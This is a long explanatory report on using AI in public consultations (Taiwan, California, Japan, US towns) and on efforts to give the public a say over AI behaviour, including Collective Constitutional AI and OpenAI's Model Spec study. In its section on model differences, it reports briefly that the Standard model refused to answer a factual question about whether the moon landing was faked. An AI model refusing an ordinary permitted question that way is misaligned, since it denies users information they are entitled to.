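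Forethought thinks that using AI to assess public figures' track records for accuracy is already roughly feasible, and that early prototypes exist. Each assessment would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Vague statements and topics where people dispute the facts are harder to score. Public figures could protect their scores by saying only safe things or deleting old posts, and some might sue. Small samples would also mislead, because even with 100 scored claims the margin of error on someone's accuracy is about 10 percentage points.

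The other three tools would highlight misleading rhetoric as people read, test AI systems for bias and flattery, and trace claims back to their original evidence. Checking every sentence in an hour's reading for rhetoric could use three million tokens and cost anywhere from one dollar to hundreds of dollars.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changing incentives, because people will lie less if lying makes them look bad. That would require very wide adoption, but most readers won't go looking for such tools. Building them into browsers and social networks would solve that problem. However, if millions of people relied on one reliability score, they would share its mistakes. Letting users choose their own trusted sources, which Forethought suggests, would help keep those mistakes independent. So would having several competing trackers built on different models.

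## What happened when governments tried it?

Governments in Taiwan, the United States and Japan have used AI or opinion-mapping software in real consultations, some with thousands of participants. It is much harder to find out whether participants changed anything than to count them, because governments tend to list everything they are doing about a subject as a response to what people said. A claim of influence is more believable if the decision came after the consultation and matches something specific that participants asked for.

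### Taiwan

Taiwan has the longest record. In 2014 students occupied its parliament to protest a trade agreement with China. Volunteer programmers who had supported them then set up vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with face-to-face meetings. Its best-known topic was Uber, in 2015. Anyone could join the discussion on Polis, which did not yet use a language model. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups, but they found common ground on insurance and the quality of taxi services. The following year the government created a category of app-based taxis with licensed drivers. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service for about two months in early 2017 over heavy fines.

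About 80% of vTaiwan's first 26 topics led to government action, a figure supporters often cite, though "action" can mean much less than a new law. Officials never had to bring vTaiwan a topic or accept its results, and after 2018 they largely stopped using it for major questions. It also depended on volunteers' spare time. On Join, Taiwan's official petition site, a ministry does have to respond to any proposal that collects enough signatures, typically 5,000.

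For a deliberation on online fraud in March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for volunteers. It chose about 450 of them so that the group resembled the population. They met by video in rooms of about ten on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform. Participants wanted online platforms to verify who was paying for an advert, and to share liability when a scam advert cost somebody money. In July 2024 Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included versions of both ideas.

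This is the clearest case of influence described here, since the proposals were specific and the law followed within four months. But the ministry held the deliberation because it already wanted to act against scam adverts, and nobody can say how much of the law would have passed anyway.

### The Los Angeles fires

In January 2025 wildfires destroyed large parts of Altadena and Pacific Palisades, in the Los Angeles area. California's Office of Data and Innovation made the recovery the first topic for Engaged California, its new platform for public discussion. The topic opened on 24 February to adults affected by the fires, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Participation was voluntary and unpaid. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, the state's final account, reports that more than 3,000 people were invited and over 900 took part.

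In the first round, residents submitted 1,289 comments about what they needed. A group of policy, disaster-relief and community leaders then used generative AI to turn the comments into 19 policy options. In the second round, new and returning participants discussed the options and voted on them, on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The five most popular became an action plan, and the state published a list of what governments and utilities were doing about each:

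| Priority | Average support | Main responses listed by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% | Executive order to speed up the work; construction under way in three areas |
| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% | Full storage tanks and backup pumps; applications for money to rebuild |
| Strengthen emergency communication networks | 86% | Outside review of emergency alerts; clearer wording and more testing |
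| Help people find financial support | 82% | Mortgage relief, fee refunds and rental assistance; help with finding it planned |
| Dedicate teams to building permits | 82% | One-stop permit centres; AI checks of building plans |

The list is long and some of the help was substantial, but little of it can be traced to the plan. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the order on power lines in March 2025, weeks after the topic opened and well before the six-month process finished. Officials could have seen early comments by then, but the state doesn't claim they had.

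In the third row, the response doesn't match the request. Residents had backed networks that keep working when mobile-phone towers fail, such as mesh networks, in which devices pass messages directly to one another. The listed actions address the accuracy and wording of official alerts, which are worth improving but won't reach a phone that has no signal.

The state connects one action to a particular request. Renters had asked not to be left out, and the county's recovery fund includes direct rental assistance. But helping renters specifically was not one of the five priorities, so if the consultation led to this assistance, it probably did so through the comments rather than the vote.

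In a *Miami Herald* opinion piece, the programme's founder and one of its designers claim that the plan is "visibly shaping decisions" on buried power lines, fire-resistant rebuilding and permits. The dates support a weaker claim, that officials were already working on several of these things and learned from the plan that residents approved.

The priorities were also easy to approve of. None of the five published descriptions includes a price, so residents could support burying power lines without considering how much it would add to their electricity bills. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) of Carnegie California, a programme partner, praises the pilot for its speed and civility but considers short, text-based exercises like this one generally insufficient for resolving complex trade-offs. Weinberg accepts that a brief format made sense for people who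 had just lost their homes.

Participants cast 3,977 votes across the 19 options, an average of about 209 per option, although 900 people took part at some stage. That is enough to separate popular options from unpopular ones, but not to rank an option with 87% above one with 86%. More reassuringly, people affected by the two fires, in different parts of the county, ranked the same needs highest.

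AI probably had its largest effect between the two rounds, because residents could vote only on the 19 options that the experts and the software had written from public input. The public recommended five of these, but Newsom's office later described all 19 as recommendations from the public.

### California's deliberation on AI

A second pilot asked state employees how to make government more efficient. It is interesting mainly for its method, which the state documented unusually well. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI* explains that researchers created the categories themselves before having a language model sort the comments. They gave up on ranking the ideas after deciding that the data couldn't support it. They also recorded every prompt and model version so that others could check or repeat the analysis.

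In May 2026 the state opened the platform to all Californians for the first time, to discuss how AI was affecting work and the economy. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a two-phase plan. People would first answer questions about their experience of AI and suggest what the government should do, and then a smaller group, meant to reflect the state's workforce, would discuss the ideas live. The questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), and small-group discussions followed.

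The organisers chose members of the live groups by lottery, only from people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. The state also collected demographic data, according to Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026), and staff could see on a dashboard which regions and industries they were not hearing from.

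Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* describes two uses of a language model. Staff could ask it plain-language questions about the comments, such as what themes were emerging, and it helped them sort and synthesise the comments for the final report. Staff found it useful for spotting policy ideas in comments that people had not written as proposals. The state also released the raw data, so outside researchers can look for views that the report left out. That is a better safeguard than most consultations offer, although someone still has to do the checking.

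In the end, over 2,700 people took part, according to a second Engaged California page titled *What we heard*. That is about one Californian in 14,500. Newsom announced the report on 13 October 2026. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), which reproduces much of the announcement, names the three themes that participants backed most:

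- accountability for AI companies when their products do harm;
- less strain on residents and the environment from the resources AI uses;
- rules on the safe use of AI, including where it is allowed.

None of these is specifically about work, although the questionnaire was. Participants may have cared more about other things, or the state may have put their concerns about jobs into broader categories when it combined the comments. Anyone with the raw data could check which explanation is right.

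The themes are also very general, though some participants made more specific proposals. One wanted developers to test models for bias before releasing them, and another wanted more openness about data centres. A legislator could turn either of those into a bill, but "accountability" doesn't specify what companies would be liable for, or to whom. A citizens' assembly of only 40 residents in Snohomish County, Washington, produced 35 recommendations in 2026. A small group that meets for long enough may give more specific advice than a larger one.

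The report came too late to affect the year's main laws on its subject. About two weeks before the announcement, Newsom had signed bills that limit the use of AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers. Unions had campaigned for the bills and got most of what they wanted, as Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. The state had planned to publish the report in September, but even that would have left little time to influence bills that were already reaching the governor.

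According to the announcement, the findings will "help guide policy decisions" and add to a framework of AI laws, but the laws it names were already in place. Earlier, in May, Newsom signed an executive order on AI and jobs, and the Office of the Governor of California (2026) promised that the results would help inform all the work under it. Officials had also promised an AI action plan based on the public's input. If the plan or the work under the order includes a measure that participants proposed and officials had not already planned, there will be stronger evidence than there is now that the deliberation influenced policy.

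### Making the programme permanent

Engaged California's clearest legislative result so far is AB 2103, which Newsom approved on 19 September 2026. It will establish the programme in statute from 1 January 2027, so that a future governor can't quietly drop it. The bill had no recorded opposition when it reached the Assembly floor, according to an analysis of the California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), and the final version passed there by 79 votes to none.

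It would have been harder to pass a law that committed anyone to spending money or following advice. The full text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 2103* (2026), appropriates no money. The office has to maintain the platform, but it has to run a deliberation only when someone has chosen a topic and at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The legislature has provided money specifically for the programme.
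2. Another state body agrees to pay from its own discretionary budget.
3. The governor has declared a state of emergency.

The third condition would cover another disaster like the Los Angeles fires. In ordinary times, the programme could exist for years without any public consultation.

The leader of either house of the legislature or the state's Secretary of Government Operations can choose a topic, which must be one the government could reasonably act on. Outside organisations can help fund the programme, but those that do can't choose topics or take part in the discussions. CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026) shows that lawmakers added this restriction while the bill was moving through the legislature. The rule is sensible for a programme that relies on philanthropic partners, particularly one that might cover AI again.

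The law does not require agencies to accept recommendations or reply to participants. Agencies with relevant expertise must help with outreach and supply data. The Assembly's analysts warned that this could cost them more than $150,000 a year in total, with no extra funding to cover it. The office must seek a diverse group of participants but does not have to use a lottery.

The most useful part may be the requirement that the office report to a legislative committee by 1 February each year. The report must say whether the government carried out the recommendations of earlier deliberations, and whether they helped solve the intended problem. If the office applies this to the fires pilot, it will have to separate the plan's effects from those of work officials were doing anyway. An independent evaluator would be better placed to do that, and Weinberg recommends one, but a yearly public report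 is more than most consultations provide.

The office is also helping California's Environmental Protection Agency build tools that use the technology to work through a backlog of unexamined public comments. The agency already has these comments, so the project doesn't depend on attracting people to a new platform.

### Bowling Green and Fort Collins

Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis again in early 2025, seven years after the conversation that researchers later used to test Claude. Residents discussed what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, as its population grew. Nearly 8,000 people took part in about a month, submitting around 4,000 ideas and casting over a million votes. Google's Jigsaw unit used its Sensemaker tool to summarise the results.

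This is an impressive turnout for a county of about 140,000 people, but a million votes is only about 3% of the total if all 8,000 participants had voted on all 4,000 ideas. The typical participant therefore never saw most of the ideas. More than half of the ideas had at least 80% agreement among the people who voted on them, partly because many were wishes that didn't mention cost, such as more medical specialists or more restaurants on the north side of the city. Polis's selection formula may also have contributed, because it favours statements that people tend to agree with.

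The results went to volunteers working on a long-term plan for the county. A plan is a reasonable outcome for a question about the next 25 years, but officials will still have to make the hard choices in later budgets about which of some 2,000 popular ideas to pay for.

Fort Collins, Colorado, had a more contentious question, about how to use a disputed piece of land. AI helped the city analyse over 4,000 long responses, which Weinberg thinks would previously have been impossible for a local government. It would have been expensive rather than impossible, because a small team could read and sort that many in a few weeks. But few cities would spare the staff, so without AI the responses may well have only been skimmed. Weinberg does not describe what residents wanted or what the city did with the analysis, so the case is evidence that a city can use such a tool, but not that residents gained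 influence.

### Broad listening in Japan

Japan's version, called "broad listening", began in Takahiro Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. Anno, an engineer and science-fiction writer, used Talk to the City to map what people were saying about the city's problems and his manifesto. He revised the manifesto during the campaign as suggestions came in. Anno finished fifth, with about 155,000 votes. Tokyo's government then used broad listening while preparing its long-term strategy for 2050.

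Anno then founded a political party, Team Mirai, which won one seat in the upper house of the national parliament in July 2025 and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. As a result, the method gained advocates in parliament, which vTaiwan's volunteers never had. The election results don't show that the method produces better policies, because voters may have liked the candidates or the party's general enthusiasm for technology.

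When a party uses the tool, its candidate can lose votes by ignoring the public's comments, which is an incentive to listen that a planning department lacks. But the candidate can also adopt only the suggestions that suit the campaign, and an AI map of public opinion can make that selection look more neutral than it is. A long government plan, such as Tokyo's strategy, can include a popular theme without committing the government to anything that residents could later check.

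### Volunteers and lotteries

Almost all of these consultations relied on volunteers. If 20% of a state's residents strongly dislike AI, and 1% of them answer a questionnaire about it, compared with 0.25% of everybody else, half of the responses will come from people who strongly dislike AI. A lottery among the respondents will not fix this, because half of the people in the draw hold that view. Balancing the group by age, region and occupation helps only to the extent that these predict people's opinions.

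California's live discussions have this problem, and Taiwan's deliberation on fraud has a milder form of it. Taiwan sent text messages to people at random, so they did not have to hear about the subject and find a website. But they still had to reply, and people who had lost money to a scam, or feared they would, were probably more likely to do so.

Self-selection does less harm when an organiser is looking for problems than when it is counting opinions. A resident's report of a dry fire hydrant is useful to the council even if that resident is not typical. But the 92% support for burying power lines shouldn't be taken as an estimate for everyone who lived through the fires, because people who were busy finding somewhere to live had less time to vote and may well have put money or permits first.

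| Case | How people joined | What can be traced to it | How far self-selection limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Open website | Law: new rules for app-based taxis | A lot for measuring opinion; less for finding a compromise between the two sides |
| Taiwan on online fraud, 2024 | Random text messages, then a balanced draw from volunteers | Law: advertiser checks and platform liability | Somewhat |
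| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | Voluntary sign-up by people affected | No law or budget clearly; possibly help for renters | A lot for the ranking; little for the list of needs |
| California on AI, 2026 | Open questionnaire, then a lottery among volunteers | Nothing yet on AI | A lot, in both phases |
| Bowling Green, 2025 | Open website | A long-term plan, but no specific law or budget | Somewhat, because turnout was high |
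| Fort Collins | Written responses from residents | Nothing that Weinberg describes | A lot, if the city treats the responses as a vote |
| Tokyo's 2050 strategy | Open comments | A strategy, but no specific law or budget | A lot for measuring opinion; little for collecting ideas |

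## How have people been given a say over AI itself?

AI companies can act on public input more directly than most governments, because they can train a model on it. When Californians advised their state on AI and work, any result still depended on officials and legislators. A company that asks a thousand people how its chatbot should behave could use their answers in its next training run. But the company chooses the questions and doesn't have to use the answers.

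### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the public to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

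The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model with a list of written principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Many thousands of these choices are then used to train the model. An older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on choices by paid workers, and outsiders can't easily tell what values those choices reflect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* makes a similar point about democratic oversight.

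Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the public's statements became training principles:

1. The organisers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants voted on statements on Polis, starting with 21 examples from the organisers. They had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. In all they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
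3. The organisers removed duplicate, offensive, unintelligible and irrelevant statements, and reworded others. This left 275.
4. They ranked these by Polis's consensus score (the product of the groups' agreement rates) and took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution.
5. They merged similar statements so that no idea would count twice, and rewrote each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became the principle about the most respectful response.
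6. They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard one, keeping everything else the same.

A statement needed much more than a bare majority to get into the constitution, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the lowest consensus score among the included statements was 0.723. A statement could reach that score with 85% agreement in both groups. Even if one group agreed unanimously, the other had to reach 72%, so the smaller group could block any statement it disliked.

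Such a high bar excludes the questions on which people most need a decision. Participants agreed about most statements, but the ones that split the groups scored as low as 0.04 and had no chance of inclusion. The constitution also doesn't settle what the model should do when two popular principles conflict, for example when the most honest answer isn't the friendliest. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and accept that resolving them needs much more human input.

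The moderators' judgment mattered too. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails and use websites, so removing that statement today would be a policy decision on a serious question about privacy and policing.

### How the resulting model differed

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's principles focused more on what it should avoid.

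The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the Public model and 72.4% for the Standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who compared their answers found no clear difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the Standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means that it would win about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's results table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

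The Public model was less biased than the Standard model on all nine dimensions of a social bias test, which asks questions with too little context to answer and measures how far a model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. The Public model was also more likely to answer factual questions on controversial subjects. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

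The model that the public helped to shape was worse at reflecting the public's political opinions. Its answers to survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. That would be consistent with the participants' request that the AI be impartial.

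None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle. The tests also compared only one model per constitution, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation in training. Training several models on each constitution would show how large that variation is.

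The effect on Anthropic's products was small. In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. One grant supported the work on generative social choice, and another went to vTaiwan and the British think tank Chatham House. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding for the time being. In its January 2024 review of the programme, it reported that public opinion had sometimes changed from one day to the next, which suggests that a single survey soon goes out of date.

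Also in 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed a thousand Americans about AI. Audrey Tang discussed the survey in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs while the report was still being written. Tang interpreted the results to mean that nobody wanted OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone" and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users.

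The largest exercise concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses using the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

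The 80% doesn't show that people agreed with the document itself. GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might have predicted people's rankings fairly well without any rules. OpenAI could test this by giving the model a blank document, or one with some rules reversed, and measuring how far agreement falls.

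The company turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed, as the automated method did not, that participants would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the answers of a million people.

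OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company changed its guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI said it was cautious because participants had judged each example on its own, without considering whether permissive rules could allow large-scale political manipulation, for instance, or weighing a demand for erotica against children's safety.

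Those are reasonable concerns, but they are also a good argument for deliberation. A citizens' assembly would have heard from safety experts before it voted. OpenAI instead asked people for their individual preferences, and then gave the lack of wider discussion as a reason not to make larger changes. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether participants would have approved.

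### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

Meta has used a more deliberative method. It works with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on "community forums", which are deliberative polls about Meta's policies. In the first large one, in December 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. A forum in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should behave.

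Most participants in the second forum accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations and seem human, as long as users knew. These conclusions suit a company that wants people to enjoy talking to its chatbots, though the requirement that users know is less convenient. A useful follow-up would check whether Meta's products meet it. In 2025 the Stanford lab started a joint forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Involving several companies should make it harder for any one of them to quietly ignore an unwelcome result.

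Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project has run Global Dialogues, which repeatedly ask around a thousand people from dozens of countries about AI, including subjects such as trust and companionship. Repeating the exercise can show how opinions change, which helps with the problem OpenAI's grantees found. Because the dialogues don't depend on a single developer, the project can ask questions that a company would avoid, but no company has to respond to the answers.

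### Leike's proposal

Even frequent surveys can't cover every question about values that a widely used model meets in a day. A user may ask how to divide an inheritance or whether to report a colleague, with details that no panel has considered. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, suggested a solution in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Leike would have representative groups of people deliberate on some questions and train a model to extend their reasoning to the rest:

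1. Small, representative groups discuss difficult questions about values, with help from AI, and the organisers record the discussions and conclusions.
2. A language model learns from these records to imitate such a discussion.
3. When a new question comes up, the model simulates how a group would discuss it and what the group would conclude.
4. Developers use the simulated conclusions to guide the behaviour of other AI systems.

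A few hundred real discussions could inform millions of answers. The model would also learn from opinions people formed after hearing one another, which OpenAI's rankings didn't capture.

The research on digital twins offers mixed evidence for this. In Jarrett and colleagues' study, models represented people much better after training on what real participants had written, which supports Leike's second step. But when Jang and colleagues simulated South Korea's deliberation on nuclear reactors, every model produced a majority for the side that lost the real one. Their agents weren't trained on recorded deliberations, so the result doesn't refute Leike.

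To test the model fairly, a developer would train it on deliberations about some subjects and have it predict the outcomes of real deliberations about others. The two sets of subjects would need to be quite different, because the proposal is only useful if the model can handle questions that no group has discussed. The developer would also have to repeat the test regularly, since a model trained on discussions from 2023 would continue to reflect the values of 2023.

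Even if the approach succeeded, the developer would still have a lot of control, because it would choose the questions for the real groups, the mix of people in the simulated groups, and when to follow the result. Outsiders could check these choices only if the developer published the recordings and let other people run the model.

### National and international efforts

Consultations about AI are already common outside companies. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* describes a case book, accompanying a campaign for public participation, that covers over 80 of them from the past five years, with more than 200,000 participants. Some produced specific advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that members of one citizens' assembly wanted private companies to have access to the Scottish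 health service's data only if they met a legal test of public benefit.

The campaign is the Citizens' Track on AI, a coalition that wants to make public deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. It mainly targets the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

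*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) set out the campaign's requests before the meeting. In the short term, the campaign wanted the UN to display findings from existing public dialogues and arrange live video links so that people in local discussions could question officials. The UN would then invite communities around the world to hold their own assemblies and report to the 2027 meeting. In the longer term, a transnational assembly would have a regular place on the agenda, and the UN would track how public input affected the discussions. Davies calls these places for public input "docking points" in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

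Davies's best evidence that this can work is a smaller project from 2025, in which England's education department commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. Teachers ran the discussions using a toolkit, and more than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks. Many stressed their relationships with teachers. Davies credits the project with changes to the government's standards for AI in schools, though his organisation was involved, so an independent account would be more convincing. The department had standards to write and could act on what students said. The UN dialogue exists mainly to exchange ideas and has no power to regulate, and even a perfect docking point wouldn't change that.

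On 31 July, after the Geneva meeting, the Citizens' Track on AI published practical recommendations for the next dialogue, which will be held in New York in May 2027. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting supports broad participation, but the themes that CADE picks out concern "multistakeholder engagement", which usually means companies, experts and campaign groups. It is not yet clear whether the organisers of the New York dialogue will also make room for ordinary citizens.

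Tang has also argued for assemblies. In an earlier conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba asked how far a broader group of people could settle questions of AI policy. Tang recommended combining several methods, including online and in-person assemblies of randomly selected people. In October 2026, Frazier (2026) interviewed Tang on the subject in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Frazier points out that demand for regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals. For example, Davies cites British figures showing that support for AI legislation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but a minister couldn't work out from them what the law should contain.

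### Democracy-washing

Democracy-washing means using public participation to make a decision look democratic when those in charge would have made it anyway. This accusation is hard to prove because outsiders can't see what a company would have done without the consultation. An easier question is how much power the company gave up.

The Democracy Levels framework, from *Democratic AI is Possible*, is designed for this purpose. At Level 0, an organisation decides everything alone. At the lower levels above that, a democratic process informs the organisation's decisions or drafts proposals for it. Higher up, the results are binding, and at the top the public also controls when to hold a process and how it works. For each of the efforts above, three questions show roughly where it stands:

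| Process | Who set the agenda? | Was the result binding? | Who could revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project; participants could add statements | No, though it trained a research model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | No; internal reviewers decided | OpenAI |
| Meta's forums | Meta, with Stanford | No | Meta |
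| Global Dialogues | Collective Intelligence Project | No | The project and its funders |
| Citizens' Track, as proposed | The UN, with input from assemblies | No; the UN would report on how it used the input | UN member states |

All of these belong near the bottom of the scale, but that doesn't make them dishonest. OpenAI called its study an early experiment, published the data, and listed doubts about its legitimacy among the limitations. Anthropic let participants write the principles and did the work of training a model on them. A company also has good reason to test a method before promising to follow the results.

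The charge is fairer when a company overstates what its process did. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. But the company can reject the survey's results, so the survey doesn't give anyone control.

A binding vote can also give people little say if the company can change the rules. In 2009 Facebook, now Meta, promised to follow users' votes on its policies if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 88% of voters opposed a set of changes that included ending the voting system. But only about 670,000 people voted, well short of the threshold of around 300 million, and Facebook made the changes.

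Control of the agenda may matter even more. In their consultations, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but did not let them decide whether or how soon to build a more powerful model. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly to make those decisions. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

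Independence would protect such an assembly from its sponsors, but it would also mean that developers and states would not have to follow its decisions unless they had agreed to beforehand. A company that wanted to answer the charge of democracy-washing could start with something smaller. OpenAI, for example, could ask an assembly chosen by lottery to decide one of the questions the company deferred, let its safety staff make their case there, and commit to the result in a contract with an outside body.

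## Is an AI-mediated process democratic?

An organisation that promised to follow the result of an AI-mediated process would still have to explain why people who disagreed with the result should accept it. More accurate software would satisfy some critics, such as those who worry that summaries leave out minority views. Others think democracy needs things that better text processing can't supply.

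### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed projects that used LLMs for deliberation or collective decisions, and judged them by six values:

- *Equality*: every citizen has the same standing in collective decisions.
- *Authorisation*: people who hold power get it from citizens and have to answer to them.
- *Participation*: taking part in politics is itself part of a good life.
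- *Conciliation*: people with conflicting interests can live together, because the losers have reason to accept defeat.
- *Transformation*: people change their views by engaging with one another.
- *Collective intelligence*: decisions improve when they draw on what many people know.

| Use of the model | What it could improve | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising contributions | All six values, if the summaries are accurate | Mistakes and political slant give the losing side a reason to reject the result |
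| Combining opinions into new statements | Conciliation, by suggesting compromises | Nobody can inspect how the model arrived at a statement |
| Representing absent people | Fidelity to voters, whom politicians often represent badly | Citizens neither take part nor change their minds |
| Facilitating discussion | Access to discussion, modestly | Willing participants are scarcer than facilitators, and people compromise more readily in person |

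The objection to summaries is mainly about quality, and Lazar and Manuali think that models could eventually overcome it. They would still hold a model to a higher standard than a civil servant. They argue that the biases of many different readers partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation that uses it.

They are more sceptical about new statements because they doubt that politics is short of proposals. The kidney reform supports this view, since the committee had dozens of simulated options and struggled to choose between them. However, the Habermas Machine produced a compromise on compulsory voting that none of the five participants had suggested.

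They also point out that participants in these experiments, much like jurors, have little at stake. They suspect that almost any way of deliberating would look good under such conditions. Tessler and colleagues concede that they don't know whether people would use the Habermas Machine in good faith if the result had real political consequences.

Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. In their view, a majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities, but an LLM does not. They would therefore keep LLMs out of formal decisions and use them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form opinions and hold officials to account. There, a model could translate, explain official text in simple language, or rank social media posts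 less divisively. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* lists similar uses, such as comparing candidates' programmes and tracking whether the winner carries out theirs.

Lazar and Manuali accept that the boundary is blurred. A summary of a consultation has no legal force, but it may determine the decision if a minister reads nothing else. An organiser could ask whether somebody with the authority to decide differently would notice if the model were wrong. If they probably would, the model is only informing the decision.

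### Opacity

People on the losing side can recount a majority vote, but they can't check an LLM's verdict by rerunning the model, because the same inputs may produce a different text. They also can't rule out bias or tampering. Lazar and Manuali consider this especially damaging to conciliation, which depends on giving losers a clear reason to accept the outcome.

Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, also wants generative AI kept out of decisions. Parent argues that asking a model to explain its answer doesn't help, because the model produces the explanation a person would most likely give, which may have nothing to do with how it reached the answer. Opaque software can also become an "accountability sink", an arrangement in which nobody has to answer for a bad decision. Checking the output properly, which is the usual remedy, takes a person as long as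 researching the information, and Parent expects the checker to be blamed for mistakes while whoever installed the system escapes blame.

Tessler and colleagues agree that opacity can undermine legitimacy. To address this, the Habermas Machine has a model write the drafts but uses an explicit voting rule to pick the winner, based on predictions of how participants would rank them. Participants could be allowed to correct those predictions. Tessler and colleagues intend the resulting text as a non-binding proposal that participants can still criticise, revise or reject.

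This answers part of the objection, because anyone can check the arithmetic of the Schulze method. But the method can select only from drafts that the model wrote, and nobody can fully explain why it wrote those drafts.

Legislators in a parliament also vote on bills that somebody else drafted, and they can't inspect the drafter's thoughts. But they can question the minister responsible, propose amendments and vote the bill down. An AI-mediated process would need equivalents, including a named person who answers for the system. It would also need a final yes-or-no vote, because a ranking always produces a winner.

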